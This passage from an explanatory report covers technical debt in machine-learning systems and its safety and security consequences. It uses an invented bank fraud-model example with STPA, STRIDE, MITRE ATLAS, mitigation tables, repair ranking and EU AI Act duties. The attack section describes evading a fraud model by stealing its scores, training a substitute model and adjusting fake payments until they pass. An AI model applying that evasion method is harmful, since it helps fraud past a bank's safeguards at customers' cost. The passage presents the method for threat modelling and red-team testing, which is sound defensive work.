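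Projects with a larger share of high-debt classes tended to have a lower Security Index, but the correlation was weak. The researchers followed a convention in which a weak correlation has a size between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. One ranking therefore accounts for at most 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in the other. Kafka, for example, had about twice Dubbo's share of high-debt classes (13.7% against 6.5%) but a better Security Index (0.40 against 0.30).

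For individual classes, Apostolidis and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between the probability of high debt and the number of alerts. Class length could explain much of this. Suppose all code produces five alerts per 100 lines, so a 100-line class has five alerts and a 1,000-line class has 50. The program that estimates debt uses measures of size, so it is likely to give the longer class a higher probability of high debt. Debt and alerts would then rise together even if debt had no effect on the number of alerts per line.

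An alert also isn't necessarily a vulnerability. One class that the researchers give as an example has 83 alerts in 399 lines, but attackers probably couldn't exploit most of them. Another, MockEngine.java, has 20 alerts, though its name suggests that it is only for testing. However, *Technical debt as an indicator of software security risk*, by Siavvas, Tsoukalas and colleagues, cites earlier work that found a close correlation between alert density and actual vulnerabilities in a program.

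Siavvas and colleagues used 12 indicators of technical debt, including duplicated code and signs of poor design, to predict whether each of 210 Java projects would have a low, medium or high density of security alerts. They judged the predictions accurate enough to be useful. But the same static-analysis platform supplied both the indicators and the alerts, so any bias in how it analyzes code could have affected both.

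They also tested the indicators on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of Java test cases in which the vulnerable classes are known. This avoids the problem with alerts. The indicators could distinguish vulnerable classes from clean ones, but the researchers built a set with similar numbers of each, and vulnerable classes are much rarer in real programs.

Suppose a predictor flags 80% of vulnerable classes and 20% of clean ones. In a set where half the classes are vulnerable, 80% of its warnings are correct. In a program with 10,000 classes, 100 of them vulnerable, it flags 80 vulnerable classes and 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of its warnings are correct. The predictor might still help a security team decide where to look first, since about 1 in 26 flagged classes is vulnerable, compared with 1 in 100 overall.

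The results vary between studies. An earlier study of 50 projects by some of the same researchers found a strong correlation between debt and the density of alerts, whereas the study of 414 projects found a weak one. The two studies measured debt and security differently, so the larger sample may not explain the difference. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) examined issues reported by SonarQube, a tool that detects violations of coding rules and estimates the time needed to fix them. The effect was small and concerned faults in general, not security.

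None of these correlations shows that repairing debt would improve security. A team in a hurry may write untidy code and also skip its security review. Tidying the code later would not replace that review. Apostolidis and colleagues describe an experiment by Gigante and colleagues that is a closer test of cause and effect. People improved code by following SonarQube's advice, and the researchers checked whether a separate security tool then found fewer flaws. Quality improvements and security fixes overlapped to some extent, but Gigante and colleagues concluded that fixing security problems takes more than improving code quality in general.

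This research is also barely relevant to most of the map. The tools measure duplication, complexity and the connections between classes. These correspond most closely to duplicated model code and architectural debt, two of the eight types without any links. The tools cannot detect a poor metric, an undeclared consumer or a feedback loop. A company can use a debt score to choose which code its security staff read first, but it needs another method for the debts that are specific to AI.

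### Turning a link into a testable chain

The claim that undeclared consumers can lead to privacy breaches is too vague to test. A team can divide it into four steps and look for evidence of each in its own system.

| Step | What to establish | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Which shortcut exists | Code, settings, access logs or a missing record |
| Enabling condition | What the shortcut allows that the team would otherwise prevent | The permission, dependency or missing check itself |
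| Failure or attack | Which event would take advantage of that condition | A past incident, or a trial in a test copy |
| Harm | Who would lose what | Records of the people or payments affected |

The team should then repair the debt in the test copy and repeat the trial. If the harm still occurs, either the debt isn't the cause or something else can also cause it. If the team cannot get evidence for a step, it should mark that step as an assumption, because even one unsupported step makes the whole chain partly a guess.

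With leftover debugging code, a team can easily establish a link that the map lacks. Finding a made-up patient's name in the logs confirms the debt. Opening the same log from an ordinary employee's account confirms the enabling condition, that people with no need for the data can read it. The failure is that a curious employee looks up a neighbour, and the harm is that the neighbour's illness becomes known.

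By contrast, the link between algorithm debt and adversarial attacks needs an experiment. Tukur and colleagues reason that a familiar algorithm is easier to attack because it is predictable. To test this, a team would have to attack its own model and a less common alternative with equal effort. If both fail equally often, familiarity made no difference, and replacing the algorithm would waste time.

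### An accident with a fraud score

Suppose the bank's fraud model writes every payment and its score, from 0 to 1, to a file each night. Years ago, the overdraft department began copying this file for a program that suspends a customer's overdraft if the average score of their payments over the past month is above 0.30. The program is an undeclared consumer because the fraud team doesn't know about it.

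The fraud team now releases a new model that scores nearly all payments higher, and raises its own threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 to keep the number of alarms steady. The release passes every test. But the overdraft program still uses a threshold of 0.30, and the number of its 20,000 customers above that level rises from 40 to 300. Overnight, 260 more people lose their overdrafts, and some of them miss a rent payment.

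System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits this kind of accident because it does not assume that something has to break. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as customers unable to pay their rent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the information that comes back to each controller. Then they ask how each command could be unsafe:

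- Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long.

Finally, they look for the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe command.

Here the command is "suspend this overdraft", which does harm if the customer is reliable. The analysts would find that the command depends on a score whose scale the fraud team can change, and that nobody tells the overdraft department when it changes. A search for broken parts would find nothing, because the model ranks payments well, the file is accurate and the overdraft program follows its rule. The map would not help either, because it has no safety link for undeclared consumers.

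STPA has a serious limitation in this case because the analysts cannot include a program in their diagram if they do not know it exists. They should therefore begin with the access log for the score file. The overdraft program's account appears there every night but is missing from the fraud team's list of users. This mismatch is the evidence for the first step of the chain.

The fixed 0.30 in the overdraft program's code and the lack of any test covering it are evidence of the enabling condition. To confirm the failure, the bank can run both models on the same month of payments and count how many customers cross 0.30 with each. To establish the harm, it can check how many of the additional 260 customers then had a payment refused for lack of funds. Some of them would have missed a payment anyway, so the bank should compare them with similar customers who kept their overdrafts.

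### An attack through the same score

The same undeclared consumer can also create a security vulnerability. The fraud team lets only 12 people open the score file, but the overdraft department keeps its copy on a server that 300 employees can use. A criminal who steals any of their passwords can copy a month of data, about 480,000 payments with their scores.

STRIDE, a method of threat modelling from Microsoft, gives the bank a way to look for such openings. The name stands for six kinds of threat, which analysts consider for each component and each flow of data:

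| Threat | Question about the copied scores |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could another program pretend to be the overdraft program? |
| Tampering | Could somebody change a customer's scores? |
| Repudiation | Could an employee read the file and later deny it, because staff share an account? |
| Information disclosure | Could somebody see scores or payments that they have no need to see? |
| Denial of service | Could somebody make the file unavailable? |
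| Elevation of privilege | Could an account that may only read the file gain the right to change it? |

By asking about disclosure, the analysts find that far more people can read the copy than the original. When they ask about tampering, they also find that an employee could raise someone's scores to get that person's overdraft suspended. But STRIDE was designed for software in general, and it doesn't cover what a criminal could do with fraud scores.

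MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE, helps with that question. It lists methods that attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated against AI systems. One method is to build a substitute for a model and practise on it. The criminal could train a model on the stolen payments and scores, then change the amount, time and shop of an invented payment until the substitute gives it a low score. This requires no trial payments, so the bank would have no unusual activity to notice. A catalogue of known methods can't rule out new ones, and neither ATLAS nor STRIDE estimates how likely an attack is.

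The evidence for the first step is the same as for the accident. To check the enabling condition, a tester can log in with an ordinary overdraft employee's account and try to open the copied file. To test the attack itself, a red team needs to try it on a test copy of the fraud model. The bank normally misses about 20 of every 100 fraudulent payments. Suppose the red team uses the stolen file to design 100 payments, and 60 get through.

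The undeclared consumer may not account for all 40 extra payments, because a red team may be more skilful than an ordinary criminal. To separate the two effects, the bank should also ask equally skilled testers to design 100 payments without the file. If 30 of those get through, skill accounts for about ten of the extra payments and the file for about 30. If 60 get through, the file made no difference to the amount of fraud, and the remaining harm is the exposure of customers' payment records.

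Here are the two chains side by side:

| Step | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | The overdraft program uses the scores without the fraud team's knowledge | The same |
| Enabling condition | The program relies on a fixed 0.30 that no release test covers | The program's copy is open to 300 employees |
| Failure or attack | A new model raises the scores | A criminal steals a password and practises on a substitute model |
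| Harm | Reliable customers lose their overdrafts and miss payments | More fraud gets through, and payment records leak |

The two chains start from one debt but need different repairs. The fraud team can prevent the accident by adding the overdraft program to its list of users and testing the 0.30 rule before each release, but the copied payments will still be on the open server. If the overdraft department restricts access to its copy, the stolen password will probably be useless, but the next change of scale will still suspend the wrong overdrafts. The bank should keep both chains under one entry on its debt list and close each only after repeating the trial that demonstrated it.

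## Choosing and ordering the mitigations

The bank's engineers now know how one undeclared consumer could hurt customers and help criminals. They also have a missing format check and a duplicated counting function to fix, and not enough time to fix everything at once. They need to know which measures would help, how much work each would take, and where to start.

Tukur and colleagues offer 34 guidelines, 8 for safety and 26 for security. The table below arranges them by the stage at which a team would normally start using them. "Repair" means a measure removes a debt or prevents new ones, as deleting an unused library does. "Warning" means it alerts people to a problem, and "limit" means it reduces the harm but leaves the debt in place. The last column lists the debts that Tukur and colleagues link to each guideline, except self-admitted debt. They do not sort the guidelines by stage or effect,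 and others might place some differently.

| Stage | Guideline | What a team does | Effect | Linked debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | AI-aware design | Shows data flows, model boundaries and update steps in design diagrams | Repair | Architectural debt, boundary erosion, configuration debt, entanglement |
| | Modular components | Divides the system into parts with stated inputs and outputs | Repair | Glue code, oversized files, architectural debt, duplicated code |
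| | Standard data formats | Agrees on one format for each kind of data | Repair | Glue code, data debt, compatibility debt |
| | Single programming language | Writes the whole system in one language | Repair | Mixed languages, glue code, compatibility debt |
| | Explainable AI (safety) | Uses models or tools that show the reasons for a prediction | Warning | Jumbled architecture, simplified metrics, documentation debt |
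| | Switching between human and AI control | Lets an operator choose whether the AI acts or only advises | Limit | Entanglement, undeclared consumers |
| Data | Data validation | Checks incoming data for format, completeness and authenticity | Warning | Data debt, pipeline jungle, correction cascades |
| | Encryption and secure storage | Makes stored and transmitted data unreadable to outsiders | Limit | Data, configuration, documentation and versioning debt |
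| | Data masking and deletion | Hides personal details and deletes old data | Limit | Data, process and documentation debt |
| | Data leak prevention | Blocks sensitive data from leaving the system | Limit | Data debt, documentation debt, unneeded dependencies, undeclared consumers |
| Training | Configuration management | Records and reviews every setting and version | Repair | Configuration debt, versioning debt, pipeline jungle, compatibility debt |
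| | Fairness assessment and bias mitigation (safety) | Measures differences between groups and corrects them | Repair | Algorithm debt, ethical debt, simplified metrics |
| | Adversarial training (safety) | Trains on inputs altered to fool the model | Limit | Algorithm debt, correction cascades, entanglement |
| | Hardened models | Uses adversarial training and similar defences | Limit | Algorithm debt, entanglement, correction cascades, architectural debt |
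| | Domain adaptation (safety) | Adjusts a trained model to new conditions | Limit | Data debt, pipeline jungle, prototype debt |
| | Secure and federated learning (safety) | Trains in several places without pooling the raw data | Limit | Configuration debt, unneeded dependencies, compatibility debt |
| Testing | Secure coding | Reviews code and scans it for flaws | Repair | Glue code, duplicated code, debugging code, defect debt |
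| | Formal verification (safety) | Proves mathematically that the system obeys a stated rule | Warning | Defect debt, test debt, jumbled architecture |
| | Red teaming and alignment | Attacks the model, then retrains it using people's feedback | Warning | Ethical debt, algorithm debt, simplified metrics |
| Release | AI bill of materials | Lists datasets, models, libraries and settings in a machine-readable file | Repair | Data debt, unneeded dependencies, versioning debt, documentation debt |
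| | Controlled access to outputs | Lets only approved programs and people use predictions | Repair | Undeclared consumers, glue code, documentation debt |
| | Access through an interface | Answers requests centrally instead of handing out copies of the model | Repair | Undeclared consumers, unneeded dependencies, glue code, versioning debt |
| | Model watermarking | Marks a model so that its owner can recognise copies | Warning | Undeclared consumers, versioning debt, documentation debt, glue code |
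| | Resource and continuity planning | Provides enough computing power and plans for outages | Limit | Configuration debt, process debt |
| Operation | Monitoring | Tracks accuracy, drift and fairness in use | Warning | Ethical debt, configuration debt, data debt, feedback loops, architectural debt |
| | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (safety) | Passes cases unlike the training data to a person | Limit | Pipeline jungle, prototype debt, simplified metrics |
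| | Input sanitisation | Cleans or rejects manipulated inputs | Limit | Algorithm debt, entanglement, correction cascades, defect debt |
| | Divergence monitoring | Investigates when duplicate models disagree | Warning | Correction cascades, data debt |
| | Consensus of several models | Acts only on what different models agree on | Limit | Correction cascades, feedback loops |
| | Redundancy and failover | Keeps a spare model ready to take over | Limit | Algorithm debt, data debt |
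| | Auditing and logging (safety) | Records inputs, outputs and internal states | Warning | Documentation debt, versioning debt |
| | Ethical black box | Keeps a tamper-evident record of decisions and reasons | Warning | Entanglement, undeclared consumers, ethical debt |
| | Threat intelligence | Follows news of attacks and newly found flaws | Warning | Unneeded dependencies, scattered libraries, boundary erosion; data, configuration, compatibility, documentation and versioning debt |
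| | Incident response | Prepares people to contain a failure and recover from it | Limit | Feedback loops, data debt, configuration debt |

Only ten of the 34 guidelines repair or prevent debt, so a company could adopt most of the list and still have the same continuing problems from its shortcuts. Some guidelines also overlap. Adversarial training is a safety guideline and also the main part of a security guideline on hardened models, and the two logging guidelines cover much the same records.

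Twelve of the guidelines address data debt, but none address requirement, build, abstraction or social debt. The only one for test debt is formal verification, which suits narrow rules such as "the robot arm never exceeds this speed". A team usually can't prove that a model recognises dogs, because nobody can define a dog precisely enough for a proof. The tests that Breck and colleagues describe in *The ML Test Score* will help more with test debt.

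Tukur and colleagues took the 34 guidelines from existing work, but decided themselves which debts to match them to. All eight safety guidelines come from general AI safety research, and most of the security ones, such as encryption and watermarking, come from general security practice. They cite the earlier survey of AI debt by Bogner and colleagues for five security guidelines (monitoring, controlled access, standard formats, resource planning and a single language). They did not test any guideline as a remedy for debt, and they write that industrial case studies or trials are still needed to show how well the guidelines work in practice.

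A measure can work well for its original purpose without reducing the debt listed beside it in the table. For example, adversarial training can make a model harder to fool but leaves its inputs just as entangled. The link between redundancy and algorithm debt is even weaker. Tukur and colleagues reason that a spare model reduces dependence on a single decision-maker, but they allow the spare to be identical to the original, and an identical copy of a biased loan model refuses the same people.

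Other catalogues have similar weaknesses. Bogner and colleagues found 46 solutions in their 21 studies, but about a third did not name any debt or antipattern. Even the most cited solutions, managing model configuration and using clear interfaces, appeared in only three studies each. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents on AI risk, and many of the measures do not specify a risk either. A team should therefore start from the chain of events it wants to break, then look for a measure that breaks it.

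### Checks on data and settings

Validating data requires deciding what to check and what to do when a check fails. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how practitioners turn machine-learning prototypes into working systems, distinguishes checks that flag a problem for a person to review from checks that stop the pipeline until somebody resolves it. Practitioners use the second kind where bad data could compromise a business decision.

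Stopping is safer for training, because the bank can keep using yesterday's model while someone checks the data. But if the bank stops the live pipeline, it either refuses every payment or lets every payment through unchecked. It needs a third option, such as a few fixed rules that take over until the data are right.

A pipeline can become unreliable if too many checks can stop it. Suppose the bank has 200 such checks, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the false alarms are independent, at least one will stop the pipeline on 18% of days. With ten such checks, that falls to 1%. The bank should stop the pipeline only for the few faults that would do serious damage, such as a missing country field, and have the other checks just raise a flag.

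Practitioners in the same study also write programs that generate artificial test data, but acknowledge that this data can't reproduce the scale and distribution of real data. They report no substitute for testing in production, for example by giving two groups of users different models and comparing the results.

Early checks probably cost less than late ones. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) argues this for annotation, the work of labelling training examples. Suppose a hospital's instructions don't say whether doctors should mark old scars. A trial with 50 scans would show that the doctors disagree, and they would relabel those 50. If the hospital found the problem after 5,000 scans, the doctors would have to check all 5,000. The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper, and it calls for controlled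 experiments to measure how many errors each stage catches.

Configuration management applies the rules for code to settings. Every change needs a reviewer, and the system saves the settings, data format and model version before each retraining. The main ongoing drawback is the delay while changes wait for review. For example, when investigators are overwhelmed during a holiday, an engineer may not be able to wait for a reviewer before raising the alarm threshold.

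If the rules don't allow for emergencies, people will find ways around them. The bank could let one engineer make an urgent change that expires after seven days unless a second engineer approves it. The threshold that somebody raised to 0.95 and forgot would then have returned to 0.80 automatically.

### Modules and access to outputs

Modular components reduce the number of places that a change can affect. In an example from Tukur and colleagues, a fraud platform has separate modules for preparing inputs, running the model and scoring cases, and uses them to detect card fraud, loan fraud and identity theft. A programmer can fix a counting error once instead of three times. But a new error in a shared module will reach all three systems, so the module needs better tests than any of the copies it replaced.

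Splitting a system into modules also helps less with models than with ordinary code, because nobody can state in advance what every score should be. The overdraft program would have failed even if the fraud model had been perfectly modular.

Dividing up old code takes a lot of work. In the survey by Recupito and colleagues, 23 of the 33 practitioners who answered about oversized files thought repairing them took high or very high effort. It usually makes sense to separate a component when a team already has to change it, because the team will need to understand and test it anyway.

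Controlled access removes the main cause of undeclared consumers. The fraud team gives each program that uses the scores its own account, records who owns it and what it does with them, and tells the owners before the scores change. Nine of the 37 practitioners who answered about this debt would repair it by closing off access. One of them warned that cutting off unexpected users is difficult and requires talking to other departments.

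Closing access too quickly can cause the accident the team wants to prevent. Suppose the overdraft program treats a missing score as 1, the highest risk. If the fraud team locks the file overnight, the program could suspend thousands of overdrafts by morning. The team should first find everyone who uses the file, agree on a date with them and try the change in a test copy.

Tukur and colleagues also recommend that other programs request predictions through an interface that requires a login and limits the number of requests. The team then has a complete list of the accounts used to request predictions. An approved program can still save the predictions in a file that 300 people can open, and if the interface fails, every program that relies on it fails too.

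### Lists of components and unused packages

An AI bill of materials is most useful when somebody finds a flaw in a component. The threat intelligence guideline is linked to more debts than any other, but news of a flaw in an image library helps the hospital only if it knows which of its systems contain that library. An up-to-date bill of materials lets the hospital search one file instead of having engineers examine every server.

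The list's completeness and accuracy depend on the information that goes into it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The study used a generator from OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security. The generator puts what a model's publisher has made public, such as the licence, settings and description, into a file in a standard format. If the publisher never described the training data, the generator can't include that information. The study also checked that each file had the expected fields, but a file can pass that check and still contain false information.

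*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) concludes that the quality of a component list depends heavily on the tool that generated it, and cites a comparison of four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects. A hospital could test a tool on one small system whose components its engineers have already listed by hand.

Some components don't appear in a program's files because the program loads them only while it runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the list with what the system loads. It also recommends identifying components by a digital fingerprint calculated from their contents instead of relying on version names. If someone alters a file called "version 4.2" without renaming it, its fingerprint will still change. The paper treats completing the list as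 continuing work, so a company should budget for maintaining the list as well as creating it.

After listing its packages, a team still has to remove the ones it doesn't need. *PyTrim* (2025) presents a tool that finds unused packages in Python programs, then deletes them from the code and from the files that specify what to install. Its developers report that it found unused packages that earlier methods could not detect. A team should still run the program's jobs that rarely run before accepting the deletions. Once a package is deleted, the team no longer has to maintain it, whereas monitoring it with a scanner takes work every year.

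### Monitoring and incident response

Monitoring helps only if somebody receives the alarm and can act on it, so each check needs an owner, a threshold and an agreed response. Many models also need a substitute for measuring accuracy, because the correct answers are not known until later. A bank may not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent, so in the meantime it has to watch signs such as the share of payments the model flags.

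The checks themselves can become a maintenance problem, as *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) illustrates. The paper covers Meta's automatic checks on software changes in general, not on AI models in particular. Meta's system labels each alarm as true or false and estimates every check's precision and its recall (the share of real problems it catches). A check that raises 50 alarms a year, ten of them correct, and misses two real problems has a precision of 20% and a recall of 83%. People soon learn to ignore such a check, even though it catches most problems.

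Meta shows each owner which checks perform badly. Owners can test a new version of a check on 30 days of stored minute-by-minute measurements before putting it into use. The company also improved the default checks for new services, which helps owners who never adjust them. A smaller company could copy the method cheaply by keeping a record of past alarms, but it should also keep the data from old failures, because a fault that occurs about once a year has only an 8% chance of appearing in a given 30-day period.

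Incident response begins where monitoring ends. For the day when false fraud alarms suddenly rise, the bank's plan might have five steps:

1. The manager on duty switches off automatic card blocking, without waiting for approval.
2. Engineers save the incoming records, settings and model version before changing anything.
3. A short list of fixed rules takes over, such as holding large payments from a country that is new to the customer.
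4. Once the engineers find the renamed field, they correct the stored records so that the next model does not learn from them.
5. Staff restore the blocked cards, contact the customers and add the missing format check to the debt list.

None of the first four steps removes the debt, but the fifth makes a repair more likely. Without it, the bank may become very good at handling an accident it could have prevented. The bank also needs to practise the plan, because fixed rules that nobody has tried for two years may refer to fields that no longer exist.

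### When a remedy adds debt

Several models that vote can be more accurate than one, but the team has to maintain all of them. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If one model takes 40 working days a year to retrain, test and monitor, three take 120, and the team also has to maintain the code that compares their answers.

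But if all three models learned from the same mislabelled scans, the majority may still be wrong in 10% of cases, and the team will have done three times the work. Before building a second and third model, the team should check whether a different model fails on different cases. If it fails on the same ones, correcting the labels is probably a better use of the time.

Logging can conflict with privacy. Tukur and colleagues suggest that a lender's ethical black box record each applicant's income and credit score, along with the model's reasons. This would help a regulator investigate an unfair refusal, but it also creates a second store of private data that could be stolen. They also recommend removing personal details and deleting old logs. The lender can do both by replacing names with random numbers, storing the key separately and setting a deletion date. Even then, a detailed record may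 be enough to identify someone.

Attackers can target the code that cleans inputs. Tukur and colleagues' sources for this guideline include a 2022 paper called *Exploiting input sanitization for regex denial of service*. In this attack, someone sends text that makes a pattern-matching program run for an extremely long time, so the service stops responding to other users. A team that adds an input filter should limit how long it can run.

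Moving to a single programming language is also sometimes not worth the effort. If a bank's payment system works well in Java and its models are in Python, rewriting either could take years. Comparing the two programs' outputs on the same thousand payments would take a few days and catch the most harmful differences, though the bank would still need programmers who know both languages.

### How practitioners manage debt

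Few practitioners have automatic tools for this work. Recupito and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened 500 people with programming experience, using questions about AI and software, and had 53 usable sets of answers by August 2022. Almost half the respondents worked in companies with about ten employees or fewer. Each respondent read short descriptions of six debts and answered questions about them.

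The label "uncommon but severe" needs care because the severity ratings may come mostly from people with little experience of the debt, as they did for undeclared consumers. Of the 37 people who answered about this debt, 29 had met it rarely or never, yet 30 rated it very or extremely problematic. Those 30 included all eight people who had met it more often, but the other 22 had little or no experience of it and were mainly judging a description. Respondents had more experience of pipeline jungles. Of the 36 who answered, 18 had met one at least sometimes, and 12 of those 18 rated this debt very or extremely problematic.

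For each debt, respondents also chose how they would find it. Adding up their answers for all nine debts gives these totals:

| Way of finding the debt | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 160 | 50% |
| No method | 87 | 27% |
| A specialist team | 38 | 12% |
| Automated inspection | 33 | 10% |

Undeclared consumers were especially hard to find, and 25 of the 37 respondents rated the effort of finding them as high or very high. Repairs were mostly improvised. The researchers classified 107 answers as case-by-case fixes, and in another 87 the respondent did not repair the debt. Automated inspection may be more common now, since the survey predates most of today's AI coding assistants, but a tool that reads code can't detect when a department copies a file by hand.

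### Ranking the repairs

Researchers have not settled on a way to rank debts. Moreschini and colleagues summarise one review that found 24 approaches and another that listed 53 factors to consider. A third found that many models for measuring debt lack validation. For a short list, a simple formula may be enough:

score = (yearly interest + probability × harm) / repair cost

Interest, harm and repair cost are all in working days, and the probability is the chance that the harm occurs within a year. The score estimates how many days the team saves in the first year for each day it spends on the repair. Here are invented figures for three of the bank's debts:

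| Debt | Yearly interest | Probability | Harm | Repair cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check for schema changes | 30 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Undeclared consumer | 2 | 0.1 | 400 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Duplicated code | 12 | 0.02 | 50 | 15 | 0.9 |

The missing schema check scores (30 + 0.3 × 100) / 20 = 3.0. The undeclared consumer comes first, with (2 + 0.1 × 400) / 10 = 4.2. If the bank counted only interest, the consumer would score 0.2 and come last, behind the duplicated code at 0.8, as debts that cause almost no daily trouble usually do.

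The result depends heavily on the probability of harm from the undeclared consumer, which nobody knows exactly. If it is 0.03 instead of 0.1, the consumer's score falls to 1.4 and the schema check moves to the top. The two scores are equal at 0.07, so the bank only needs a reasonable judgement about whether the probability is above or below that.

It could run its last ten versions of the fraud model on the same month of payments. If one of them changes the scores enough to suspend many reliable customers' overdrafts, that suggests a 10% chance of this happening with each release, or about 19% in a year with two releases. Ten versions are a small sample, so the true chance could be much lower, but the result is still better evidence than a guess.

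A measure that limits the harm and takes little work can also change the order. Suppose an alarm for sudden rises in suspended overdrafts takes two days to build and two days a year to maintain, and would reduce the harm from 400 days to 100. It would save 0.1 × 300 = 30 days a year, or 28 after maintenance, so it scores 28 / 2 = 14 and the bank should build it first. Repairing the consumer then scores only (2 + 0.1 × 100) / 10 = 1.2, less than the schema check.

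That is a sensible order, but it is also how a temporary safeguard becomes permanent.

When the number of days is fixed, the repair with the highest score is not always the best choice. With 20 days, the bank could repair the consumer and save 42 days in the first year, or add the schema check and save 60. It can't do both, and no other repair in the table fits into the ten days left after repairing the consumer. The schema check is therefore the better choice, even though its score is lower. With 30 days, the bank can do both, and the order hardly matters.

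The choice also depends on how long the system will stay in use. Duplicated code scores 0.9, so the repair takes about 14 months to break even. If the bank plans to replace the system in six months, it should leave the duplicates alone. Another review that Moreschini and colleagues summarise lists 14 criteria for repaying debt, including the system's expected life, effects on customers and whether a workaround exists.

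Working days are a poor measure of harm to people outside the company. The 400 days might cover answering complaints, restoring overdrafts and paying compensation, but they don't include the harm a missed rent payment does to a tenant. If a debt could cause a robot to injure someone, the formula could still put it at the bottom of the list because the injury is unlikely and the repair would take a lot of work. The team should first separate the debts that could cause serious harm, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and repair or contain any that exceed it. It can then use the formula to order the rest.

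### Legal duties and standards

Some repairs are not optional. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Several of these duties correspond to measures in the table of guidelines:

| Duty in the AI Act | Measures that help | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10): relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Data validation, fairness assessment, records of data sources | A format check can't show that a group of people is missing |
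| Technical documentation (Article 11) | AI bill of materials, configuration management | A list of versions doesn't explain why the team chose an objective or threshold |
| Automatic records of events (Article 12) | Auditing and logging | Somebody still has to read the logs |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Monitoring, failover, adversarial training, red teaming | Tests cover only the failures and attacks that somebody thought of |

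Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning and feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. The Act also requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so a company can't protect privacy by deleting them every week.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

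An undeclared consumer could affect which of the Act's duties apply to the bank. The Act's entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud model may not count as high-risk. But the overdraft department uses the same scores to decide who may borrow, which could count as assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The bank would need a lawyer to decide whether this applies, and the lawyer would have to know about the overdraft program.

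The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and less specific. It divides the work into four functions, which fit a debt list fairly well. "Govern" covers who owns each entry and who may accept a risk, and "map" covers tracing a debt to the people it could affect. "Measure" includes tests and monitoring, and "manage" includes ranking the repairs and responding to incidents. The framework does not provide the bank's probabilities or specify which library it should delete.

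A legal duty can override the ranking. Suppose the bank's loan model keeps no automatic logs, and adding them would take 25 days and score only 0.5. If the model is high-risk, the bank must add the logs by December 2027, even if every other item on the list scores higher.
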